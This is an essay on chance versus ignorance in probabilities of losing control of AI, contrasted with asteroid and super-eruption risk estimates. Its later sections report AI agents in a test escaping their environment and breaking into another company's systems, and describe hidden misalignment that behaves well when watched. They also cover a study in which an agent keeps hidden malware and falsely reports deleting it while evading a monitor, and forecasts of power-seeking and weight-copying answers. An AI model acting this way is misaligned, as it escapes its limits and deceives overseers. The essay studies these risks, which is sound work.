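# Chance and ignorance in the probability of losing control of AI

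## Two kinds of uncertainty and the event they concern

In writing on AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. Researchers, executives and forecasters estimate the probability of this event and of the disasters that might follow. The best known of these estimates is informally called P(doom), a person's degree of belief that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

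People quote percentages for losing control of AI as they do for natural disasters, but the evidence behind them differs. The probability that a large asteroid will strike the Earth this century rests mostly on counts of asteroids and craters. No such count exists for loss of control, so experts fall back on best guesses, according to a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Listeners easily miss this difference, as an example in the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on P(doom), shows. A strategist told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century. The strategist was reporting a state of belief, but the average viewer hears an estimate of how likely that outcome is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, compares a P(doom) of 15% with the probability that a bridge will collapse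 and argues that the two numbers differ in structure.

Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a dice game) comes from variation between trials that the model in use treats as random. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from not knowing a fixed fact, and more knowledge could reduce it. Most real questions contain both. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses a warning detector as an example. Analysts may not know how often it gives false alarms, but they could find out by testing it. Even if they knew the rate exactly, they could not predict whether a false alarm would occur today.

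Each kind of uncertainty has its own kind of probability. A chance is a probability thought to belong to the process itself, and it shows up in long-run frequencies. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1.

### A coin of unknown bias

A drawer held two coins that look alike. One is fair, and the other lands heads 75% of the time. Someone has taken one out, and a bettor who cannot tell which gives each a credence of one half. The result of the next toss is a matter of chance, but the choice of coin was settled before the betting began, and the bettor is uncertain about it only because they don't know which one was taken.

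To get one probability for heads, the bettor takes each possible state of the world, multiplies the credence in that state by the chance of the event if that state is the true one, and adds up the results:

P(event) = Σ credence(state) × chance(event | state)

For the coin, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The bettor should take any bet on heads whose odds imply a probability below 0.625.

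But neither coin has a 62.5% chance of heads. If the bettor tossed the coin on the table 10,000 times, it would land heads about 5,000 times or about 7,500 times, and almost never about 6,250 times. The overall probability is an average of the two coins' chances, weighted by how likely the bettor thinks each coin is to be the one on the table. This doesn't matter for a single toss, where, according to *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020), the two uncertainties combine into uncertainty about one event.

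They come apart as soon as the bettor can learn something. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the prior odds of loaded to fair are 1 to 1, and a head is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 times as probable from the loaded coin as from the fair one. Three heads in a row multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, which gives 3.375 to 1, or a credence of about 77% that the coin is loaded. Using the new credences in the first formula raises the probability of a fourth head from 0.625 to about 0.69.

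Only the bettor's credences changed during those three tosses; the coin's chance of heads stayed the same. If the bettor had known from the start that the coin was fair, the probability of a fourth head would still be 0.5. How far a probability should shift with evidence therefore depends on how much ignorance went into it, which cannot be determined from the number alone.

Learning can also make the bettor less certain. Someone who began 90% sure that the coin was fair would be only 73% sure after three heads.

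### The probability of a frequency

Engineers faced the same problem with machinery whose failure rates they did not know. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a vocabulary for it that risk analysts still use. Statisticians had argued for two centuries over whether probability is a feature of repeated experiments or a state of mind. Kaplan and Garrick held that both sides were right but were using the same word for different things. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. These terms correspond closely to chance and credence.

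Kaplan and Garrick used the first idea to give the second a scale. If a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a person's confidence in drawing a number no higher than 632 is, by convention, "probability 0.632". Anyone can then use the same scale for a horse race or any other event that will happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick wanted to be able to do this because the accidents that worried them were rare and some had never happened.

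They then put two questions about a coin. What is the probability of heads on the next toss? And if someone tosses it 10,000 times, what fraction will be heads? A single number answers the first. The second calls for a curve that spreads credence over all the fractions that might turn out to be the true one, and this curve is what they meant by "probability of frequency". Averaging over it gives the answer to the first question:

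P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

where φ is the frequency and p(φ) the density of credence at that value. The two-coin case is the simplest instance, with half the credence at 0.5 and half at 0.75. Nobody can go the other way. From 0.625 alone one cannot recover the two coins, because a single coin with a known 62.5% chance of heads would give the same figure.

The working case is a turbine that sometimes shuts itself down. The unknown is the number of shutdowns per year that the plant would average over millions of years of running. An analyst forms a prior from what engineers know of the design and from the record of similar plants, then uses Bayes' rule to update it with the plant's own record. The result is a probability curve over possible rates, which supports statements such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no higher than this". Audiences always ask risk analysts how confident they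 are in their number. That question has no clear meaning if the number is itself a degree of confidence, but if the number is a rate, the curve gives the answer.

The imagined repetition is harder to specify for an AI transition than for a turbine. A turbine runs under much the same conditions every year, so it is clear what many such years would look like. To imagine powerful AI arriving a million times, we first have to decide what stays the same each time, and the frequency of losing control depends on that decision.

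The list of states is another weak point. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, writes out the same total-probability formula and notes that a possibility the analyst left off the list does not widen the error bars, because it isn't in the calculation. Suppose the drawer also held a two-headed coin. After twenty heads in a row, a bettor who had never considered that coin would be almost certain of having the loaded one and would put the probability of another head at 0.75. A bettor who had given the two-headed coin a 1% probability at the start would now give it about 86%, and would put the probability of another head at about 0.97. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add a category for "other" scenarios and to treat the fact that none had yet occurred as evidence about its frequency. This allows for unlisted possibilities but doesn't tell the analyst how much probability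 to give them, and Fauriat would reply that any such category is one more choice made inside the frame.

### Does the line run through the world or the model?

The discussion so far has treated the toss as random and the identity of the coin as fixed, but both labels can be challenged. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an observer who knew everything about how the coin left the thumb could predict the landing better than chance. What looked like aleatory uncertainty would then be missing knowledge.

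*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), the paper that most later work on the distinction cites, classifies uncertainties by the modeller's judgement about what is worth trying to find out. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none.

Ignorance about which coin is in play can also become part of the chance. Suppose a dealer puts both coins back and draws one at random before every toss. The probability of heads is again 0.625, but now about 6,250 of 10,000 tosses come up heads, and three heads in a row don't change the probability of heads on the fourth toss.

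In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing methods of seismic hazard analysis compared two ways to model a region in the eastern United States. One scatters future earthquakes at random over an area, and the other assumes particular faults whose number and position are unknown. Both give about the same average hazard, but far more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the second model. The panel also noted that a rational bettor should offer the same odds just before a coin is tossed, when all the uncertainty is aleatory, and just after it has landed under someone's hand, when all of it is epistemic.

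Some go further and hold that all uncertainty is ignorance. *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy* (2017) plainly states this view, with one possible exception in quantum mechanics, where nature itself might limit what we can know.

Other engineers disagree. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer, so that an engineer is "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". Longer records of the wind on a building, for example, improve the estimate of how it varies but do not reduce the variation. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, also class aleatory uncertainty as objective and say that it would remain even with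 complete information.

The best case for real chances is the decay of a radioactive atom, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives as its example of an obviously objective probability. Wind and coins make a weaker case. Collecting more wind records does not reduce the variation in wind, but this does not show that no other knowledge could. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that engineers still disagree about what a calculated failure probability means, after more than fifty years of using them. A minority refuse to use probabilities for epistemic uncertainty at all, though *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) agrees with the majority that there is no reason to avoid them.

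Once an analyst has fixed a model, labelling an uncertainty as chance or ignorance affects the calculation, whatever the labels' metaphysical standing. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that shared ignorance makes events dependent. If the coin's bias is known, each toss is independent of the last. For the bettor, who does not know the bias, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5625, or about 0.406. Treating the tosses as independent would give 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.391. For ten heads in a row, the correct figure is about three times the one that assumes independence.

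### What counts as loss of control

A probability must also refer to a specific event, and sources describe loss of control differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that the field has no common, clear definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The same paper quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without specifying whether they could regain it.

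*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the "no clear path" wording and makes explicit that people may cede control passively as well as lose it to systems that undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. If two forecasters agree about everything else, one who counts both a slow, voluntary handover and loss of control to such systems must give a probability at least as high as one who counts only the latter.

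Loss of control and extinction are different events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that even if control is impossible to regain, the outcome need not be extinction or catastrophe; the likely futures range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Some of those futures would count as existential catastrophes even though people survive. An existential catastrophe involving AI could also happen without loss of control, since people could use a perfectly obedient system to make a weapon that kills everyone. If someone thinks loss of control has a 10% probability, and that extinction would have a 30% probability if it happened, then their probability of extinction by that route is 3%. One person's 10% for loss of control and another's 3% for extinction may therefore be consistent.

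According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires AI systems that can undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Their propensity depends on alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make a capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Ordinary training and testing may suffice, or developers may need methods nobody has yet found.

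If there is a fact of this sort about the systems that companies are going to build, it resembles the coin already taken out of the drawer. The total probability of losing control is then the sum, over levels of difficulty, of the credence in each level times the chance of loss of control if that level is the true one. Experts can disagree about either factor. They may also have no agreed way to assign credences to the levels, a condition that *The use of multiple models within an organisation* includes under "deep uncertainty".

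## How asteroid and eruption probabilities are obtained

Probability estimates for natural disasters usually start from a record of past events. Specialists correct the record for missing events and fit a curve that relates size to frequency. They then read the rate for the size of concern off the curve and convert it into a probability for a given period. This conversion is simple arithmetic, and most of the work and disagreement is in the earlier steps.

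### Counting eruptions

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) went through all these steps in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*. They measured an eruption's size by its magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7, so an increase of one means ten times as much material. A "super-eruption", of magnitude 8 or more, throws out at least a trillion tonnes. The largest known eruption of the last 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia, reached 9.1.

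Their record was a database of 1,379 eruptions from those 100,000 years. It has large gaps, because it includes an eruption only if the deposit survived and somebody found it. To see where the gaps were, the team plotted the running total of eruptions in each size class against time. If eruptions happened at a steady rate and all were recorded, each plot would be a straight line. The real plots bend because more eruptions are missing from earlier periods. For each class below magnitude 7.5, the team chose by eye the date after which the record looked complete, and dropped everything older. Most of what remained came from the last 2,000 years. For larger eruptions, they kept the full 100,000 years and allowed for some undiscovered ones.

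The recorded magnitudes also cluster at whole numbers, probably because volcanologists round them. The team sorted eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers so that rounding would seldom put an eruption in the wrong bin.

They then fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of magnitude 4.5 and above, with a ceiling at 9.3. The curve uses data on common eruptions to help estimate the rate of rare ones. Eruptions of at least magnitude 4.5 happen about once every five years, but the record contains only four between 7.5 and 8.5, too few to estimate their rate precisely. The trend in the other classes suggests there should have been about three times as many, so perhaps eight more have yet to be identified. Rougier and colleagues accept that this method would be inappropriate if super-eruptions had a fundamentally different mechanism from ordinary ones.

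### From a rate to a probability

The curve gave a return period, or average wait, of 17,000 years for eruptions of magnitude 8 or more. The rate, written λ, is therefore one per 17,000 years.

To turn a rate into a probability for a period of length t, divide the period into n short slices. If the rate is steady, each slice has a probability of about λt/n of containing an eruption. If eruptions are independent of one another, the probability that every slice passes without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The probability of at least one eruption is whatever remains:

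P(at least one in time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

This is the Poisson formula. For one century λt is 100/17,000, or about 0.0059, and the probability of a super-eruption comes to 0.59%.

Independence means that one eruption makes the next neither more nor less likely. On this model a super-eruption is never overdue, and Rougier and colleagues warn that return periods can mislead non-experts. The assumption of a steady rate is harder to defend. Eruption rates at high latitudes rise when melting ice sheets reduce the weight on the crust. The team found no evidence that the worldwide rate of the largest eruptions had changed in 100,000 years, but a moderate change would be hard to detect from so few eruptions.

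Even if the rate is steady, nobody knows exactly what it is. The 95% interval for the return period runs from 5,200 to 48,000 years. The Poisson formula converts those limits to probabilities of 1.9% and 0.21% per century, a ninefold spread. For eruptions of magnitude 5 or more, which are common, the interval is only 11 to 17 years. The spread at magnitude 8 is epistemic uncertainty, which Kaplan and Garrick treated as a probability of frequency, and more fieldwork could narrow it. But a geologist who knew that the return period was exactly 17,000 years would still give a super-eruption this century a probability of 0.59%, and on this model the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

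The interval covers only the errors that the team built into their model. In 2004, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer used 42 super-eruptions from the last 36 million years to estimate a return period of between 45,000 and 714,000 years, or 0.22% to 0.014% per century. The two ranges barely overlap. Rougier and colleagues suspect that the longer record is missing many eruptions, because older deposits have had more time to be eroded or buried, and that the eruption rate may have varied over millions of years.

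### Asteroids that nobody has found

Astronomers can count asteroids before they hit anything. They estimate how many they have missed by checking what share of the asteroids a telescope detects are already in the catalogue. The asteroid researcher Alan Harris explained this method in an article reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* (Morrison, 2008). If 80 of 100 detected asteroids are already in the catalogue, it is roughly 80% complete. The actual calculation is more complicated because some asteroids are harder to see than others.

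*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often an asteroid at least 140 metres across, big enough to devastate a region, hits the Earth. The team generated 5 million imaginary asteroids from *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population that corrects for what telescopes miss, and simulated the orbit of each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth. Three hits in 750 million asteroid-years is 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying this by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of that size gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years, which the Poisson formula converts to a 0.9% chance of at least one impact per century.

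The result is rough because it is based on three hits. One fewer hit would have given 6 impacts per 100,000 years, and one more would have given 12. Other recent estimates are lower, at 1 to 4.

The figure has the same form as an eruption rate but reflects a different kind of uncertainty. An asteroid's current position and velocity almost completely determine its path over the next century, so every undiscovered asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit the Earth in that time. Astronomers apply a frequency to the whole group because they don't know where its members are. Once they find an asteroid and start to measure its orbit, they can estimate its own chance of hitting the Earth.

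### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid about 60 metres across, named 2024 YR4. The first orbit calculations showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, and later ones that it might hit the Moon on the same day. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the January figure below and the date on which astronomers formally ruled out an Earth impact. The February figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and the April and June figures from a later NASA update (2025).

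| Date | Earth impact in 2032 | Moon impact in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | 1.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| 2 April 2025 | excluded on 8 March | 3.8% |
| 3 June 2025 | excluded | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | excluded | excluded |

The 3.1% impact probability of 18 February was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Two days later it had fallen by a factor of eleven, though the asteroid had done nothing unusual. For about a week, light from the full Moon had kept telescopes from seeing anything so faint, according to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. The probability fell when large telescopes could measure the asteroid's position again.

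*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes how the probability of this asteroid hitting the Moon was calculated. A computer generated 10,000 orbits consistent with the measurements up to mid-2025 and ran each one forward to December 2032. The asteroid hit the Moon in 426 of them, which gives a probability of 4.26%. The orbits were candidates for the asteroid's one real orbit, not repeated trials, so at least 9,999 of them were wrong, and the 4.26% expresses ignorance of which one was real.

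Once an asteroid's orbit is known, chance hardly affects its path. The main complication is a slight push from the heat the asteroid radiates. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that not knowing the size of this push widened the uncertainty in 2024 YR4's 2032 position by only 5%. The size of the push is also a fixed fact that astronomers could measure.

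### Why the probability rose before it fell

As measurements improve, the region where the asteroid might be in 2032 shrinks. While the region includes the Earth, the Earth takes up a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rises. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to zero. The European Space Agency gave this explanation on the day its own figure peaked at 2.8% (ESA, 2025).

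The measurements that de Wit and colleagues report for the Moon allow a numerical check of this. On one axis of the plane in which astronomers plot the flyby, the asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 km from the centre of the Earth. In 2025 the best estimate was 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A bell curve with those values has 4.2% of its area in the impact range, close to NASA's 4.3%.

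Suppose the best estimate stays at 269,000 km and only the precision changes. With a standard deviation of 69,000 km, three times the real one, the probability of impact would be 1.5%. With 11,500 km, half the real one, it would be 6.3%. At 3,000 km it would fall to 0.2%, and at 720 km to zero. As measurement improves, the probability therefore quadruples before falling to zero, even though the best estimate is the same miss throughout.

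Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026 achieved a precision of 720 km. They also moved the best estimate to 280,610 km, about 28 of the new standard deviations from the nearest path that would hit the Moon. The move was only half of one old standard deviation, well within what astronomers had thought possible, so NASA (2026) described the result as a gain in precision and not a shift in the orbit. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km above the lunar surface.

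Astronomers who know this pattern should not discount a rising figure in advance, because the calculation already accounts for the likely fall. Among many asteroids that each have a 3.1% probability of impact on good evidence, about 97 in 100 will end at zero and 3 in 100 at certainty, which averages to 3.1%. A fall to zero is far more likely, but a rise to certainty is a much larger change, so the expected change is zero.

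An earlier alarm ended without any new observation. In late 2004, the asteroid Apophis, about 375 metres across, briefly had an impact probability of almost 3%. Micheli and colleagues recount that astronomers then searched an archive and found images of it taken three months before its discovery. Adding the positions from those images ruled out the orbits that led to an impact.

### How surveys lowered the risk without moving an asteroid

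In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years, in a programme known as the Spaceguard Survey. Its supporters said it was making the world safer, but some of their colleagues objected. Morrison (2004) collected the exchange in *NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction*. David Tholen, an astronomer at the University of Hawaii, argued that only moving an asteroid could change the risk. He reasoned that if no large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, the risk is zero and always was, and the survey only lets people find that out.

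Harris agreed that the situation is completely deterministic but still held that finding asteroids lowers the risk. He treated the risk from undiscovered asteroids as their number multiplied by the probability that any one of them will hit. Finding an asteroid and checking its orbit reduces the number by one but doesn't change the probability. In his 2008 article, he called the risk from asteroids already found and cleared "retired".

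Tholen was using "risk" for a fact about the asteroids, and Harris for a credence about them. Tholen's usage is consistent, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to pay for a telescope, because the risk for this century is then already either zero or one and nobody can say which. Harris's usage gives planners a number. The survey could also have raised that number by finding an asteroid on a collision course. To lower the risk in Tholen's sense, engineers would have to push any asteroid on a collision course aside. NASA has tested this method with its DART spacecraft, which hit the moon of a small asteroid and changed the moon's orbital period by 33 minutes.

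By June 2008 astronomers had found 742 of an estimated 940 asteroids larger than 1 km, or 79%. The largest are the easiest to see and do the most damage, so Harris judged that those already found had accounted for more than 90% of the impact risk. Astronomers can rule out impacts from these asteroids only for as long as they can predict the orbits, about a human lifetime. Over longer periods, the impact frequency for the whole population applies again.

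Progress is slower with smaller asteroids. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, estimated that about 38% of those larger than 140 metres had been catalogued, and expected a planned NASA space telescope to raise this to about 76%. If none of the newly found asteroids turned out to be dangerous, the share of the risk not yet ruled out would fall from 62% to 24%.

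The estimate also fell because surveys showed that asteroids between about 50 and 500 metres across are scarcer than a 2003 NASA report had assumed. Harris calculated that this revision alone reduced the expected deaths from undiscovered asteroids from about 300 a year to about 80. It changed the estimated rate of impacts, much as Rougier and colleagues changed the estimated rate of super-eruptions when they revised the return period, whereas clearing an asteroid means establishing that a particular object is not on course to hit Earth.

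### Why specialists largely agree on these numbers

Probability estimates agree most closely where the mechanism is best understood. Gravity governs an asteroid's path, and everyone who calculates one uses the same laws. Several centres tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 with different methods, and Faggioli and colleagues report that the centres' results matched closely. On 18 February 2025, NASA put the probability of impact at 3.1% and ESA put it at 2.8%. Three groups separately analysed the 2026 Webb images and found consistent positions for the asteroid. Volcanologists have no comparable equations for what happens beneath a volcano, and their estimates differ more.

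Smaller, more common events help researchers estimate the probability of larger ones in both fields. Eruptions of magnitude 5 and 6 constrain the lower end of the frequency curve that extends to magnitude 8. For asteroids, Nugent and colleagues point out that the estimated impact frequency has stayed broadly the same since 1958, although surveys have found thousands more objects. They infer that undiscovered asteroids probably follow similar kinds of orbits to the known ones. They make an exception for objects from other star systems, because surveys might be missing a whole class of them.

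This helps to estimate whether something will strike, but not whether civilisation would survive it. Morrison wrote in 2004 that scientists knew rather little about what would trigger a collapse. Raising the assumed minimum size of an asteroid that could cause one from 1.5 km to 2 km halved the estimated frequency of such impacts, and the choice of size was a judgement. A calculation of the probability of extinction by asteroid therefore combines a well-measured frequency with a guess about the aftermath.

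Measurements can also bear directly on the outcome for a known asteroid, unlike for an eruption or an undiscovered asteroid. No instrument can show whether a super-eruption will happen this century. But every centre used new positions of 2024 YR4 in its calculations, and by 8 March 2025 no orbit that fitted the data hit the Earth, whatever astronomers had believed in January. Researchers dispute whether any evidence about AI could force agreement in that way.

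## Which parts of loss of control are fixed and which vary

Loss of control depends on many unknowns of different kinds, whereas astronomers tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 had one main unknown, its orbit. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026). That event depended on what training had made the agents inclined to do, which of many possible outputs they happened to produce, and how OpenAI's staff had built the environment. Permanent loss of control would depend on these and other factors, which the table sorts into five layers.

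| Layer | What is settled | What varies | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How learning systems generalise | What a given training method tends to produce for a given effort | Nothing, until the method or effort changes | Results of the method on existing models |
| The aims of one trained model | Whatever its weights determine | Nothing, until someone retrains it | Its behaviour and, in part, its internal workings |
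| Differences between training runs | The outcome of every finished run | The outcome of runs not yet made | How often repeated runs go wrong |
| Random sampling in use | The probability of each output for a given input | Which output comes up | Rates of misbehaviour over many queries |
| Human and political choices | Decisions already taken | Who deploys which system, with what safeguards | Adoption, incidents and laws |

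A neural network learns from examples and must then generalise, which means extending what it has learned to new cases. How it does this depends on mathematics and data, regardless of what anyone believes. The difficulty of alignment is also fixed regardless of belief, but only for a given training method and amount of effort.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights, which determine how probable each output is for any input. A model with concealed misalignment has harmful aims but behaves well whenever misbehaviour would be caught. Whether a particular model is like this is a fact about its weights, even if nobody can find it there. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), it would be hard to find because developers fit an enormous number of free variables to data rather than assembling a model from parts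 they designed, so they have no blueprint to consult. Partly for this reason, the paper calls the uncertainty about advanced AI largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance rather than chance.

"Aim" may be too simple a word for what the weights contain. A model can act as if it had one goal under one set of instructions and a different goal under another. The weights determine this whole pattern of behaviour, but people can disagree about whether it amounts to an aim.

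Human choices are the hardest part to classify as fixed or varying. A foreign forecaster might treat a government's decision to halt a deployment as a chance event. The ministers making the decision can't, because it is up to them. They need a separate probability of loss of control for each option, and an average over the options is of little use to them. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to adopt AI faster than they can control it. If so, an outsider can partly predict companies' choices, and many companies will err in the same direction.

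### One hidden aim under two labels

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard. If it is easy, 1% of training runs produce a model with a hidden harmful aim, and if it is hard, 40% do. A company that thinks these equally likely should put the probability that its next run will produce such a model at 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 20.5%. This probability reflects both ignorance about whether alignment is easy or hard and chance, since even a company that knew alignment was hard could not tell whether its next run would be among the 40%.

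Once the run finishes, the weights exist and the model either has a hidden aim or doesn't. The probability that it has one is still 20.5% until someone examines the model, but all the uncertainty is now epistemic. If the company plans another run, whether that run will produce a model with a hidden aim again depends partly on chance.

A regulator deciding whether to permit the training method needs to know how often its runs produce a model that would cause loss of control. To decide whether to permit this particular model, the regulator needs to know whether its weights would lead it to do so. A perfect tool for reading weights would answer that question for this model but would supply only one data point about the method.

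Runs of the same method differ because training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order. Researchers can train a small model many times and count the bad outcomes, but repeating the largest runs would be far too expensive. Comparing models from different companies is a poor substitute, because their data and methods differ too.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and, usually, drawing one at random. The same question can therefore get a refusal thousands of times and then, once, instructions for making chlorine gas. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, then

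P(at least one bad output) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million probability of occurring on each query, a developer who tests 1,000 queries has a 0.1% probability of seeing it. After users send a million queries, the probability that it has occurred at least once is 63%.

Testing millions of queries in advance takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues test a small sample and extrapolate from how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. They fit this trend to the ten highest values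 in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a trend.

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from samples of 900, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. To test it on misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that cast Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then gave it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average.

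Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work. The more recent *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates elicitation probabilities directly by searching a model's internal activations for rare cases. These estimates could be better inputs to such forecasts.

These are real frequencies, and the randomness behind them is as close to pure chance as anything in the five layers. But they apply to single outputs, and one bad answer is not loss of control. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. A model with hidden misalignment would misbehave in situations unlike the tests, and a larger sample of test queries would not reveal how often those situations arise.

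### A loss-of-control score

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the conditions for loss of control in individual models. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks covering misaligned motives, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied each model's three scores because they reasoned that loss of control requires all three conditions at once. The products ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

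To test whether the score predicted failures, the team built 20 scenarios in contained environments, with 20 cases each. In one scenario, an agent analysing malware could keep a hidden copy and report that it had deleted everything. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful objective and another model monitoring it failed to notice. Across the 13 models, the score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When the team compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57.

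The result is useful for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, but it rests on only 13 models. A standard calculation puts the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 at about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that assumes the models are independent, though five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The correlation also can't be used to convert a score of 0.17 into a probability of losing control.

The failure rates depend on how the team wrote the cases. In the malware scenario, the agent's standing instructions included hiding the copy. The test therefore measures how readily a model carries out a harmful plan it has been given, not how often it would form one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score on simulations because real loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed. Touzet and colleagues similarly regard capability scores as inputs to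 a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself.

The same work shows why alignment difficulty has no single value. The team retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to weaken its misaligned motives. Training against all five motives they had measured reduced its failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25, but its average on five general benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 83.5. Training against only the motives on which it had scored badly reduced the failure rate by the same amount, and the benchmark average fell only to 85.7. When they also told the monitor which forms of evasion to expect from this model, the failure rate dropped to 0.22.

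The question of how hard it is to align a model has no answer until someone specifies a method, a budget and a standard of success. The answer is then fixed, though people may not know it, just as they may not know an asteroid's orbit. But companies choose the method and the budget, so someone who says there is a 30% probability that alignment is "too hard" is partly judging how learning works and partly predicting how much effort companies will make. A better method could lower that probability without changing any fact about learning.

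### Counting incidents

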